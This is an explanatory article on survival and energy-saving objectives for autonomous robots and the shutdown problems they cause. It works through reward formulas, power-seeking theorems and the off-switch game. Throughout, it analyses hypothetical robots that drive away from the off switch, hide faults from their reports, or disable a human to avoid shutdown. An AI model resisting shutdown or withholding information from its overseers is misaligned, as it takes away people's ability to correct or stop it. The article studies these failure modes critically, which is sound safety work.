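# Self-preservation and energy saving as built-in criteria for autonomous robots, and the control problems they create

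## What a built-in survival or energy criterion is, and why robots are given one

An autonomous robot senses its surroundings and selects its own actions. Most such robots work for a few hours at a time on a specified job, close to people who can recharge and repair them. For robots that must run for months or years, designers have proposed a further criterion for the machine's own condition, which is to stay in operation, keep its energy supply safe, or use little energy. They model this criterion on living organisms, which have to stay alive whatever else they do. Unlike an organism, a robot has owners, who may want to switch it off or use its electricity for something else.

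The builders of a robot that patrols a warehouse for a year with nobody on site can specify which aisles it checks, how often, and what it reports, but they can't predict everything that will happen during the year. A pipe may leak, somebody may move the charging dock, a wheel may start to drag, or the owners may call and ask for a look at the back door. Any of these can make the patrol conflict with keeping the battery charged or protecting the motors in a way that no list of instructions anticipated. A single built-in criterion that applies in every situation looks like a simple solution.

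Such a measure is a global criterion, meaning that it applies to everything the robot does, whatever its current task. The task objective is what the users want from the robot, here a well-watched warehouse. Battery charge and motor temperature are essential variables, quantities that must stay within limits if the robot is to keep working. The target value of an essential variable is its set point, and deviations in either direction count as bad. Long-term autonomy is the ability to work for long periods without continuous human maintenance and supervision. The Stuttgart roboticist Serge Kernbach calls it "long-term independency" in *Concepts of Symbiotic Robot Organisms* (2010), a chapter of the Springer volume *Symbiotic Multi-Robot Organisms*. His definition requires robots to reach their design goals in a variety of environments with no infrastructure or services from humans. The warehouse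 robot is only a mild case of autonomy by that standard, since the building supplies its electricity.

Much of the argument over these criteria uses the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error. After each time step the program receives a reward, a number that rates what has just happened. Its policy is the rule that gives an action for each situation. In the standard form, which *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* sets out, learning looks for the policy with the largest expected value of

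$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}R(t)$$

where $R(t)$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and below 1, makes later rewards count for less. A designer who wants a learning robot to look after itself will usually do it by changing $R$.

A designer may not need to build in a survival criterion to make a robot recharge. A robot whose only objective is to patrol a warehouse will still return to its charger, because it can't patrol with a flat battery. This is instrumental self-preservation, which means staying operational only because another goal requires it. If the objective is to keep the warehouse well watched and a newer machine does that better, nothing in the objective counts against switching the old robot off. In built-in self-preservation, staying operational is a goal in itself, so the robot still has a reason to stay on after it is no longer needed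 for the job. The two can look identical for months, since both kinds of robot recharge when their batteries run low. Their behavior differs only when staying on doesn't serve the job. Deleting a survival term from the reward removes built-in self-preservation but leaves the instrumental kind unchanged.

### Early machines and a fictional law

Built-in survival criteria are about as old as electronic robots. In the late 1940s the neurophysiologist Grey Walter, working in Bristol, built small wheeled robots called tortoises. They steered by light, and when their batteries ran down they could enter a lit hutch and recharge. In the same years the psychiatrist Ross Ashby developed the subject's central concept of essential variables, which an organism must keep within limits to survive. He defined adaptive behaviour as whatever keeps them there. His homeostat, a device of four linked electrical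 units, changed its own wiring until its readings returned to within bounds. Man and Damasio (2019), in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, cite it as a machine with some self-restoring stability.

Neither machine had a job, but in 1962 the psychologist Masanao Toda described a thought experiment about a robot that did. His "fungus eater" collects uranium ore for its makers on a distant planet and runs on wild fungi that it must find. The ore and fungi may be in different places, so the robot must keep choosing between working and refuelling. In the 1990s the ethologist David McFarland and the computer scientist Luc Steels studied the same problem in real robots, which they called self-sufficient and which had to work for their electricity.

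The popular form is older than any of these. In Isaac Asimov's robot stories of the 1940s, the Third Law of Robotics requires a robot to protect its own existence so long as this does not conflict with the first two laws, which concern protecting humans and obeying them. The Edinburgh computer scientist Robert Fisher begins his discussion of real machines with this law in his essay *Is your robot afraid of dying (and why you should care)?*, but notes that it works better as a plot device than as engineering.

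### Four ways to write the criterion, and a penalty for energy

The crudest form is a survival bonus, a fixed reward $b$ for every time step in which the robot is still running:

$$R(t)=R_{\text{task}}(t)+b \ \text{ while the robot runs,}\qquad R(t)=0 \ \text{ afterwards.}$$

A simple survival criterion is a fixed bonus $b$ for every time step the robot keeps operating. Designers of simulated walking robots often use something similar to discourage policies that fall over early. The robot receives the same bonus whether its battery is at 5 per cent or 95 per cent, so it has to learn from experience that a low battery ends the bonuses sooner. Over an unlimited future, the discounted bonuses add up to $b/(1-\gamma)$. With $b=1$, that is 100 points when $\gamma=0.99$ and 1,000 when $\gamma=0.999$. A designer who raises the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.999 to make the robot plan further ahead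 therefore also multiplies the reward it loses by stopping by ten, while the reward for a single errand stays at, say, 50 points. How this affects the robot's response to an off switch is a question for formal analysis.

Drive reduction ties the reward to the essential variables. The fullest statement comes from neuroscience, where Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, wanted to explain why food rewards a hungry animal. They describe the body at time $t$ by a list of variables $H_t=(h_{1,t},\dots,h_{N,t})$ with set points $h_i^*$, and define the drive as the distance between the two:

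$$D(H_t)=\sqrt[m]{\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left|h_i^*-h_{i,t}\right|^{n}}$$

An outcome that changes the body by $K_t$ then earns the fall in drive:

$$r(H_t,K_t)=D(H_t)-D(H_t+K_t)$$

The exponents $n$ and $m$ set the shape of the drive, and Keramati and Gutkin need $n>m>1$ to account for the behaviour of real animals. If the warehouse robot's one essential variable is battery charge, with a set point of 80 per cent, then $n=4$ and $m=2$ make the drive the square of the deviation from that set point, measured here in steps of ten percentage points. Charging from 40 to 50 per cent lowers the drive from 16 to 9, which gives a reward of 7. Charging from 70 to 80 gives a reward of 1, and charging from 80 to 90 gives −1. The same amount of electricity therefore brings a large reward when the battery is low and a negative one when it is already at its set point, a difference that a survival bonus cannot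 express.

Keramati and Gutkin also prove that a policy which maximises the discounted sum of these rewards minimises the discounted sum of deviations from the set point. In discrete time the algebra takes one line:

$$\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^{t}(D_t-D_{t+1})=D_0-(1-\gamma)\sum_{t\ge 1}\gamma^{t-1}D_t$$

The starting drive $D_0$ is fixed, so the robot can raise the left side only by keeping the later drives small. This requires discounting, because at $\gamma=1$ the rewards cancel in pairs and only the first and last states matter. A robot that lets its battery fall to 3 per cent every night and recovers by morning would then score as well as one that never leaves the safe range. Keramati and Gutkin compare the undiscounted case to a hill walk on which every climb cancels a descent.

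A policy trained this way can act before a deficit occurs. In one of their simulations, a cue came an hour before a forced drop in body temperature, as in experiments where laboratory animals received alcohol injections. The simulated agents learned to warm themselves at the cue because that kept the total deviation smaller. A robot with the same reward could learn to recharge before a long night, or before any other event that had previously preceded a loss of power.

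However, the theorem covers only the drive, which limits its use for robots. Once the designer adds a reward for patrolling, the robot maximises the sum of drive and patrol rewards, and someone has to decide how many points of drive a missed patrol is worth. The designer also has to supply a value for being switched off, because the formula assigns none. *Emotions, diffusive emotional control and the motivational problem for autonomous cognitive systems* (Gros, 2009) had already proposed much the same scheme for artificial systems. The physicist Claudius Gros calls the essential variables "survival variables" (battery status is his standard example for a robot) and treats the distance from target as an inverse measure of the chance of surviving. Any action that raises this chance triggers a positive learning signal. Under this interpretation, a robot that learns to associate its off switch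 with the end of its operation has at least a candidate value for being switched off.

In evolutionary robotics the criterion can do without any reward. There a population of control programs competes, the successful ones leave altered copies, and the designer normally scores each program on its behaviour. Selection by survival drops the score. In a simple version each program draws on its robot's energy store, stops for good when the store is empty, and copies itself with small random changes to another robot whenever the store passes a threshold. The fitness of a program $c$ is then

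$$w(c)=\mathbb{E}\left[\text{copies that } c \text{ leaves before its energy reaches zero}\right]$$

Kernbach calls this implicit fitness, measures it by energy balance and number of offspring, and classes it as unbounded, unlike explicit fitness, which the designer writes down. The result may not count as built-in self-preservation, because the value sits in the selection process. Man, Damasio and Neven (2022), in *Need is All You Need*, object that in earlier simulations of this general kind, the designer's fitness function culled the population without the simulated agents ever registering it. Selection may produce a program that has a strong tendency to seek energy but no line of code that mentions it, so an engineer who wants to remove the tendency has no term to delete.

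The remaining way to specify the criterion is in a sentence, as in Asimov's law. Language models have made this practical because the robots they control take orders in ordinary prose, so an operator can write that the robot must keep itself operational. The effect depends on the wording. "Keep the battery above 20 per cent" can serve as a hard constraint, which every action must satisfy but which earns nothing extra once satisfied. "Protect your own existence" sets no level at which the robot has done enough. Neither sentence specifies how much the criterion counts against other goals, as the weights in a reward function do, so that depends on how the program interprets the text.

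An energy-saving criterion is a different thing from all of these, although discussions often run them together. It subtracts a penalty proportional to the energy the robot spends:

$$R(t)=R_{\text{task}}(t)-\lambda e_t$$

where $e_t$ is the energy spent in step $t$ and $\lambda$ is the price of a unit of energy in task points. A robot with a battery set point loses nothing by driving an extra lap if the dock is near and the charge is ample. Under the penalty, every lap costs the same whether the battery is full or nearly empty. The two criteria can even recommend opposite actions. A long drive to the charger is a sensible purchase for a robot that values stored energy, and a plain expense for one that has to keep consumption down. A robot that values its own survival and a robot that is merely frugal will also differ over being switched off, since a machine that is off consumes nothing.

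### Kernbach's two driving forces

A survival criterion and a task objective in the same robot may conflict, and Kernbach again gives the clearest early statement of this problem. He was writing about a family of European projects on "multi-robot organisms", in which small mobile robots work separately as a swarm, dock to form a larger body with legs or arms, share energy inside it, and separate again. He writes that two forces drive such a collective, a design goal and an adaptive fitness. The design goal is what engineers built the system for. Fitness is whatever the adaptive machinery responds to as the robots change their controllers, functions and shape.

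The chapter relates this to how plastic the system is. Kernbach sees no essential conflict in a system that only tunes a few parameters, because it cannot drift far. A system that can rewrite its own controllers and rebuild its own body can adapt completely away from its purpose, which creates "a new conceptual problem of a long-term controllability". Much also depends on what the system adapts towards. Kernbach calls a goal that concerns the system itself a self-concept, and he distinguishes bounded self-concepts from unbounded ones. Maintaining a steady internal state is bounded. Achieving the best possible internal stability as the organism grows in size and variety is unbounded, and so is increasing performance without a stated target. A system can reach a bounded goal and then stop using further resources on it, but there is always more it could do towards an unbounded one.

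Kernbach proposes that engineers either state the goal so that it stays the same through every adaptation, while allowing many routes to it, or limit the adaptation. Both proposals are sensible, but neither is worked out. He names symmetries, conservation laws and templates as devices for an invariant goal, but does not show how to turn "watch this warehouse" into one. Limiting adaptation takes away some of what made the robots attractive for unsupervised work. The argument is also conceptual, and Kernbach reports no case in which a collective stopped doing its task because it had adapted.

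In *Multi-Robot Organisms*, Kernbach, Scholz and colleagues (2011), from the same group, propose a test called "100 Robots, 100 Days" that illustrates what a robot community organised around survival would look like. A hundred robot modules of several types go into a complex but structured area that they have never encountered and that changes slowly. It holds enough electricity for all of them, but the main supply is in wall sockets 30 to 40 centimetres above the floor or in gaps in the structure, where no single robot can reach. The sockets also switch on and off in varying order. The robots can survive only by docking together to form organisms tall enough to plug in. Meanwhile, they carry out surveillance and drag dead modules to a "graveyard". Ideally, no human maintains or supervises anything for the hundred days.

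The first proposed measure is the number of robots still alive after a given number of days. The second rates abilities such as object recognition, attention and anticipation. The third compares robots that died for lack of energy with robots that died of hardware faults, as an indication of how well the collective adapted. None of them measures how much of the area the robots watched, which a buyer of patrol robots would want to know. The omission is defensible in a research challenge about long-term independence, because the challenge studies survival. Kernbach and colleagues also present the challenge as a long-term goal that is very hard to realise in full within an academic project.

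In *On Three Challenges of Artificial Living Systems and Embodied Evolution*, a position paper for a European Commission workshop in November 2011, Kernbach warned of "developmental drift" in highly plastic systems. He listed as open questions whether the forces behind long-term development can be controlled, and whether energetic survival leads by itself to new capacities such as self-replication and self-repair.

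### Whether a robot should have something to lose

Some self-preservation in robots is hard to object to. Fisher gives the example of his vacuum cleaner, which returns to its charging station without any sign of panic. A robot with no such mechanism would collide with things, overheat, miss its repairs and be easy for any malicious passer-by to harm. Fisher thinks the wasted money and lost knowledge are reason enough to prevent this. The dispute is over the larger claim that a machine needs a stake in its own survival to be intelligent at all.

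Man and Damasio make that claim from the perspective of neuroscience. They observe that artificial intelligence research usually equates intelligence with achieving goals, which leaves open whose goals these are. They argue that an intelligent agent in a changing and unpredictable world should have a "meta-goal of self-preservation", as organisms do through homeostasis, which keeps the body's internal state within the range compatible with life. In creatures with minds, feelings indicate how well that regulation is working. Machines with an analogous process might therefore acquire a motive of their own and a way to evaluate their behaviour, and under some conditions might come to care about what they do. The proposal relies on soft robotics, in which robots are built from pliable materials.

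*Self-Concern Across Scales* (Sims, 2022) illustrates the argument with a robot that recognises threatening dogs 99 per cent of the time but makes no move to avoid their teeth. The robot has done its assigned task, yet it seems to lack something basic. Sims, a philosopher, concludes that tasks set by designers measure the designers' intelligence more than the machine's, and that the machine's own intelligence has to be built on self-maintenance. The example does show that recognition without avoidance is a poor design for a robot among dogs. But a robot with purely instrumental self-preservation would also avoid the dogs if being bitten would reduce the work it could do, so the example cannot by itself establish the need for a built-in criterion.

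Man and colleagues tested the idea on a neural network that classifies images of handwritten digits. They made the network vulnerable to what it classified. Digits from 0 to 4 lowered its learning rate, the size of the correction it makes after each error, and digits from 5 to 9 raised it. At regular intervals the network could "ingest" a digit or reject it, and it chose by simulating how each option would change its accuracy on recent examples. If it misread a digit, it therefore mispredicted the digit's effect on itself. To make the world unstable, they swapped the labels of two randomly chosen digits between 0 and 500 times in each pass through the data.

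With no swaps, an ordinary network with a constant learning rate was the most accurate, and the vulnerable network was only slightly less accurate with up to about ten swaps per pass. At 500 swaps per pass, a far less stable environment, the ordinary network fell to near chance level while the vulnerable one kept learning. The results were similar on a second set of images, which showed clothing.

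It is unclear how much of the gain came from the vulnerability. The comparison networks had either a constant learning rate or one that wandered at random. None of them tuned its learning rate by the same simulated look-ahead without depending on the digits, and such a network might have done as well or better. Man and colleagues note that they did not compare their method with the standard algorithms that adjust learning rates automatically. The network also raised its learning rate when the swaps came fast and was slow to lower it again in calm periods. It protected its capacity to learn, but it had no battery and could not be switched off, so the experiment is relevant to adaptability and much less relevant to a robot that guards its own operation. In their closing remarks, Man and colleagues ask "what could possibly go wrong?" with robots optimised for self-preservation, and refer to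 the 2019 proposal to give the machines further feelings so that they can grasp the self-interest of others. Neither paper tests that proposal.

Gros is a more guarded ally than a summary of his scheme suggests. Building in a survival instinct poses no problem of principle, he holds, and keeping its body functioning is the primary task of any cognitive system. But a system with nothing else would spend all its effort on raising its probability of survival, including at times when survival is not in question, and he considers that a bad use of resources. Curiosity would serve it better then. So he puts a second layer on top, artificial emotions that take over once survival is secure, and he thinks human-level intelligence from logic and a survival instinct alone is probably impossible. (He also stretches the concept a long way. A chess program, for Gros, has its chance of winning as its one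 survival variable, which turns any objective whatever into a form of survival and erases the distinction between the task and the machine.)

Fisher, by contrast, questions whether a fear of ending would help a machine that chooses between actions. The fear makes evolutionary sense in humans, because our ancestors had to live long enough to raise children. But a robot's program can be backed up, copied and given a new body if the old one breaks. Fisher argues that a machine has no reason to fear being turned off if it has a sound backup and can count on somebody to turn it on again. He regards the backup as largely a matter of engineering and the restart as largely a matter of trust. Fear could also keep the machine from an action that is right from a wider point of view. He wants a robot to avoid damage as a sensible owner would, because damage is expensive, and to be able to accept its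 own loss when the alternative is worse.

His substitute for Asimov's laws is a weighted sum. For a decision $d$ by a machine $a$ it reads

$$\kappa_1\varphi_1(a,d)+\kappa_2\varphi_2(a,d)+\kappa_3\varphi_3(a,d)$$

where $\varphi_1$ covers changes in the health of the people affected, $\varphi_2$ changes in their well-being, and $\varphi_3$ changes in the health of the machine's own mind. The body hardly counts. Fisher calls these terms costs and then requires that the decision should not decrease their sum, which makes sense only if one reads them as values, but the intention is plain enough: the robot is free to pursue its own business so long as it leaves things no worse overall. On this accounting a shutdown with a good backup costs next to nothing.

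Fisher gives no figures for the weights, but the proposal depends on them, since a large enough $\kappa_3$ makes the robot behave like the fearful one. He expects the limits on self-preservation in a very capable machine to be "soft", like human inhibitions against killing. He also concedes that a machine without fear might still have a motive to resist being turned off, because it might conclude that it had as good a right to exist as the people about to do it.

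## Formal arguments that a survival criterion works against the off switch

A survival bonus gives a robot a reason to keep its off switch from working, and the discounted sum of rewards determines how strong that reason is. The argument assumes only that the robot picks the action with the highest expected total reward, not that it feels fear or wishes to live. Arbital's *Shutdown problem*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, describes the machine designers would like instead, one that suspends itself safely when a button is pressed and does not try to prevent the press.

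### What staying on is worth

Leave the robot's task aside for the moment. If it stays on, its bonus of $b$ points per step is worth $b/(1-\gamma)$ in total, and if it is off it earns nothing. Now suppose somebody is about to press the switch, and the robot can prevent it at a one-off cost of $c$ points, perhaps by abandoning an errand to drive out of reach. Prevention pays if

$$\frac{b}{1-\gamma}-c>0,\qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad b>c(1-\gamma)$$

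With $b=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.99$, staying on is worth 10 points. If the robot loses 2 points by avoiding the switch, it still comes out 8 points ahead. It complies only if the bonus $b$ is below $2\times 0.01=0.02$, a fifth of the value the designer chose. At $\gamma=0.999$ the limit drops to 0.002. The robot can use whichever method of avoiding the switch loses it the fewest points, so the designer achieves nothing by increasing the loss from one method if another with a small loss remains.

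Trying to avoid the switch can benefit the robot even when the attempt might fail. A method that works with probability $p$ is worth $10p$ points, so if trying it uses up 2 points, the robot gains on average whenever the chance of success is above one in five. Even a temporary delay of $k$ steps is worth $b(1-\gamma^k)/(1-\gamma)$ points, which first exceeds 2 at $k=23$. If a step lasts one second, the robot gains by giving up 2 points to delay its shutdown for 23 seconds.

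A designer could make the bonus very small, but the robot may then learn poorly. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) reports training a simulated walker with survival bonuses of 0, 1 and 5. Without a bonus, the learning program had too much difficulty discovering even a basic gait. With a bonus of 5, it collected the bonus and neglected the rest of the reward. A bonus of 1 gave clearly the best walking. The walker had no off switch, and its bonuses are not on the same scale as the 0.02 above. But a designer will presumably choose the bonus that makes the robot learn well, and that value may exceed the limit for compliance.

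### Before and after the task

The task also gives the robot a reason to stay on. Suppose a delivery robot will earn 50 points for a parcel that is 20 steps from its destination. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, the delivery is now worth $50\times 0.99^{20}\approx 41$ points. If someone switches the robot off on the way, it loses 41 points without a survival bonus and 51 with one. If avoiding the switch takes away 2 points, the robot would avoid it in both cases.

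Once the parcel has arrived, the robot without the bonus loses no points by being switched off, so it has no reason to give up even a fraction of a point to stay on. The other robot would still lose 10 points, because its bonus doesn't depend on whether its owners have any further use for it.

The comparison also shows that the instrumental motive can be much stronger than the motive from the survival bonus while it lasts, and it isn't always brief. If patrolling earns 0.1 points a step and the objective sets no end date, the patrol is worth 10 points by the same formula, as much as the survival bonus. The instrumental motive disappears only if the objective allows for the work to be finished or for another machine to do it equally well. Designers can write such a condition into a task, but a plain survival bonus has none because the robot earns it on every step it is running.

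### When the argument applies

None of this can happen unless the robot's choices can affect the switch or whether anyone uses it. Even if the robot can't reach a breaker in a locked room, it could stay away from the people who carry the remote control, or leave out of its report a fault that would have prompted them to press it.

The robot's model of the world, or its past experience, must also cover shutdown. A robot that plans ahead must represent that pressing the switch ends its rewards. A robot that learns by trial and error must have encountered the switch in training and learned from data that included the consequences. *On Reward Function for Survival* (2016) describes an agent that moved around a simulated grid, finding food and avoiding poison, with a battery that lost 1 per cent at every step. It learned to survive from survival rewards alone. The described setting has no off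 switch, so the same training would teach an agent to guard its battery but not how to respond to a switch.

Finally, shutdown must count as a loss. This depends on the reward assigned to being off, and programmers often set that number without deciding to. The issue came up in imitation learning, where a program infers a reward from demonstrations by an expert and then learns to earn it. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) treats the end of an episode as an "absorbing" state, which the agent enters and never leaves. If that state pays $r_{\text{off}}$ per step, then the return at the final step $T$ is

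$$R_T=r(s_T,a_T)+\frac{\gamma\, r_{\text{off}}}{1-\gamma}$$

where $r(s_T,a_T)$ is the reward for the last action. Standard programs simply stop adding at step $T$, which is equivalent to setting $r_{\text{off}}=0$. Whether zero is a good or a bad outcome then depends on the sign of the other rewards. In the experiments of *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020), agents with positive rewards at every step failed to complete tasks whose completion would have ended the episode, and agents with negative rewards showed a bias towards ending it. Nobody had given these agents a survival criterion. The positive numbers had the effect of one. (Energy penalties, which are negative, can make ending attractive for the same reason.)

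A simple recharging vacuum cleaner meets none of these conditions. Its program selects among sweeping, turning and returning to the dock, and its power button works whatever the program is doing. It may get stuck where nobody can reach the button, but it doesn't go there to avoid being switched off. It has no model of the button and has learned nothing from earlier presses. It also doesn't add up rewards as it cleans, so there is no total that switching it off could reduce. Its designers may well have wanted it to keep itself charged, but they wrote this as a fixed rule to return to the dock when the battery is low. The rule doesn't affect what the robot does in other situations. The designers would create the problem if they replaced the rule with a survival bonus and a planner that searches for the best way to earn it.

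### The instrumental argument

The older and better-known argument, which Steve Omohundro made in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), draws on microeconomics and reaches a similar conclusion without any survival criterion. Chin (2026), in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, summarises the four subgoals that Omohundro expected in any efficient goal-directed system: to improve its own efficiency, to protect its goal from alteration, to acquire resources, and to avoid destruction or shutdown. A chess computer whose only goal is to win would have a reason to stay on during the game. Omohundro called these tendencies drives, meaning that they will be present unless something specifically counteracts them.

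Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, illustrated the point about shutdown with a robot that fetches coffee, which it can't do if it is switched off. He later formalized the example in an online exchange reproduced as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. The robot is rewarded only for delivering the coffee. There is some probability, however small, that a human will switch it off on the way, and the robot has a button that disables the human. The policy that maximizes reward then includes pressing the button.

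If the coffee is worth 1 point and the chance of interruption is 1 per cent, pressing the button raises the robot's expected reward from 0.99 to 1. Because pressing carries no penalty, the robot gains from it at any probability of interruption above zero. If there were a penalty of more than 0.01 points, the robot would leave the button alone. A survival bonus worth 10 points raises the amount at risk from 1 point to 11, so the robot would accept a penalty of up to 0.11 points. Once it has delivered the coffee, it would still accept a penalty of up to 0.10 points to remove the same risk, while Russell's original robot would accept none.

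Russell's example depends on one chosen objective, so it leaves open how typical the result is. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, address this with theorems about Markov decision processes, which are models that list the possible states of the world, the actions available in each, and the chances of moving from one state to another. They leave the reward unspecified and ask which actions would be best under most rewards. They define the power available in a state $s$ as the average, over a range of reward functions $R$, of the best the agent could achieve from there:

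$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_R\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\right]$$

Here $V^*_R$ is the value of the best policy under reward $R$. Subtracting $R(s)$ removes the reward for starting in $s$, and the fraction in front keeps the result finite as $\gamma$ approaches 1. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a state with no exit has a POWER of 1/2, the average of a single draw. If the agent can either stay in a state or move permanently to a second one, the first state has a POWER of 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws.

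Turner and colleagues define "most" by taking any reward function and considering every way of redistributing its values among the states. An action tends to be optimal if it is optimal in at least as many of these rearrangements as the alternative. For shutdown, they consider an agent that maximises its average reward over an unlimited future, and they represent being off as a terminal state, which the agent can't leave. If the agent can reach at least two other states where it could remain indefinitely, more rearrangements favour ending up somewhere other than the terminal state.

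In a small example, a robot can spend the rest of time at its dock, at the front window, or switched off, and these states give rewards of 3, 2 and 1 points per step in some order. Being off gives the highest reward in two of the six possible orders, so the best policy avoids shutdown in the other four. If the dock and the window each also give a survival bonus of 1.5 points per step, the better of them gives at least 3.5 points, while being off gives at most 3. The best policy then avoids shutdown in all six orders, and any larger survival bonus has the same effect.

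The use of average reward matters because an average over an unlimited future gives no weight to one-off losses of reward, so an agent of this kind would accept any finite loss to avoid the switch. The earlier limit of $c(1-\gamma)$ shows the same thing, since it falls to zero as $\gamma$ approaches 1. Turner and colleagues also prove results for every discount factor, but these require the options after one action to contain an exact copy of the options after another, a condition they acknowledge is hard to satisfy.

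The theorems have other limits. They cover optimal policies in finite models, and learned policies in complicated environments are rarely optimal. They also assume that the agent sees its whole environment, but real robots see only part of theirs. The count treats all rearrangements of the reward equally, although designers try to pick good ones. It also depends on how the modeller represents shutdown. If "off at the dock" and "off in the aisle" were separate states, being off would be optimal more often. More power also does not always make an action more likely to be optimal. Turner and colleagues construct an environment in which the action that leads to more power is optimal with a probability of only one third. They state that they have not proved that superintelligent machines will seek power.

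The philosopher David Thorstad raises a different objection in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). He distinguishes the claim that something would help an agent achieve its goals from the claim that the agent will pursue it. Money would serve many of his goals, he writes, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the welfare of others and the rule of law. He argues that neither the informal arguments nor Turner's theorems show that machines would pursue power to the point of disempowering humanity.

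This is a good objection to the instrumental argument, but a survival bonus avoids half of it. The robot is then built to pursue survival, so nobody has to infer that it will do so because survival is useful. The other half still applies, because the robot's other goals may outweigh the bonus. In the example above, a robot that loses 1,000 points for injuring someone will not injure anyone to save 10, but it may still drive away or shut a door. This is far less than the catastrophe Thorstad has in mind, though it would be enough to stop a warehouse owner from turning off the machine.

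### The off-switch game

Russell and his colleagues looked for an objective that would make a robot accept its off switch. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proposes that the robot should aim at what the human wants while being unsure what that is.

The robot is considering an action whose value to the human is $U$. The human knows $U$, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot can carry out the action at once and bypass the human, for example by disabling the switch. It can switch itself off, which has a value of 0. Or it can announce the action and wait, leaving the human free to allow it or to press the switch. A rational human allows the action when $U$ is positive and presses the switch when it is negative. Waiting is therefore worth $\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)]$, which is never less than the value of acting or of switching off.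 The robot's gain from waiting, over the better of the other two options, is

$$\Delta=\min\{\mathbb{E}[U\mid U>0]\Pr(U>0),\ \mathbb{E}[-U\mid U<0]\Pr(U<0)\}\ge 0$$

and it is strictly positive whenever the robot thinks that both signs of $U$ are possible. If $U$ is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, the gain is about 0.40. With a mean of 1 it is about 0.08, because the robot is already fairly sure that the action is good.

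The result depends on the human's press giving the robot information about whether its action is good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast the human with a bolt of lightning, which may also stop the robot but does so whether or not the action is good. A robot gains nothing by leaving itself exposed to lightning, or to a human who presses at random. They give the example of an autonomous car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler a large red off switch. They model an imperfect human as one who makes mistakes mostly when little is at stake, and find that the robot still waits if it is uncertain enough and the human is reliable enough. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in a model where the robot learns from the human's stated preferences. When the human is imperfectly rational, the robot leaves its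 switch alone only if it is uncertain.

However, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a robot which is less sure than its evidence warrants produces less value for its users, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. The game also has only one round, and the human's decision is the robot's only source of information. With another source, the robot might disable the switch, learn what it needed from that source, and then decide for itself.

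### Adding a survival bonus to the game

The robot in the original game places no value on its own operation. The following worked example, which is not from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, extends the game by giving the robot an additional $w$ points if it is still on at the end. The human still decides based on $U$ alone.

If the robot acts without waiting, it stays on for certain, and its expected total is

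$$\mathbb{E}[U]+w$$

If it waits, it receives $U+w$ when the human allows the action and nothing when she presses the switch:

$$\mathbb{E}[U\mid U\ge 0]\Pr(U\ge 0)+w\Pr(U\ge 0)$$

Subtract the value of acting from the value of waiting. The cases in which the human allows the action cancel out, which leaves

$$\mathbb{E}[-U\mid U<0]\Pr(U<0)-w\Pr(U<0)$$

The robot waits if this is not negative. Dividing by $\Pr(U<0)$ gives the condition

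$$w\le\mathbb{E}[-U\mid U<0]$$

The right-hand side is the average harm in the cases where the human would switch the robot off. The robot never does better by switching itself off, because waiting has a positive value whenever $w$ is positive.

For a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the average harm is

$$\mathbb{E}[-U\mid U<0]=\sigma\,\frac{\varphi(\mu/\sigma)}{\Phi(-\mu/\sigma)}-\mu$$

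where $\varphi$ is the height of the standard normal curve and $\Phi$ is the area under it to the left of a point. With $\mu=0$ and $\sigma=1$ this is $0.3989/0.5\approx 0.80$. With $\mu=1$ and $\sigma=1$ it is $0.24197/0.15866-1\approx 0.53$.

| Mean of $U$ | Standard deviation | Chance that the human presses the switch | Largest bonus at which the robot still waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | 84% | 1.29 |
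| 0 | 1 | 50% | 0.80 |
| 1 | 1 | 16% | 0.53 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2% | 0.19 |

The limit shrinks as the robot becomes more confident that its action is good. Training and experience would normally make a robot more confident, so a bonus that was harmless when the robot was new could exceed the limit a year later, even if the bonus stayed the same.

These limits are also small compared with the total survival bonus over time. If $w$ is the total discounted bonus $b/(1-\gamma)$, measured in the same points as $U$, the earlier robot with $b=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.99$ has $w=10$. To keep $w$ under 0.80, the bonus per step would have to be below 0.008.

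Human error lowers the limit further. The same algebra works for any human, with the average taken over the cases where she presses the switch. Some of those presses stop good actions, which reduces the average harm. With a mean of 0 and a human who presses entirely at random, the average harm is zero, so any positive bonus makes the robot bypass her.

Making the robot more uncertain about $U$ would raise the limit, but the robot would still be certain of $w$. In the original game, a press is evidence that the robot's action was a bad idea. It gives a robot that is certain of $w$ no evidence about whether staying on is worth the points. A designer could restore the original result by removing the bonus and letting the robot value its own operation only as far as the human does, but that would mean giving up built-in self-preservation.

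### LeCun and Zador's reply

The best-known reply to the instrumental argument is that machines have no survival instinct unless someone gives them one. Yann LeCun, then at Facebook, and the neuroscientist Tony Zador made this case in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a 2019 opinion piece for Scientific American. They argued that natural selection gave animals this instinct, but that AI systems did not go through that process and had no need to evolve one, so their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set.

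Russell answered with the coffee robot, whose behaviour involves no instinct. LeCun replied in the *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* that the robot's self-preservation disappears once it has brought the coffee, and that its owner can then turn it off. He also thought that only a foolish designer would give a powerful machine an open-ended objective without safeguards, and compared doing so to building cars without brakes. Zador doubted that attacking the human would be the best plan, since people might retaliate or build robots to protect themselves, which amounts to saying that $c$ is large. Russell responded that Zador had changed the problem, because disabling the human was the best policy in the model Russell had defined. As evidence that capable people do choose bad objectives, Russell cited Facebook's maximising of clicks, which LeCun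 said the company had stopped several years earlier.

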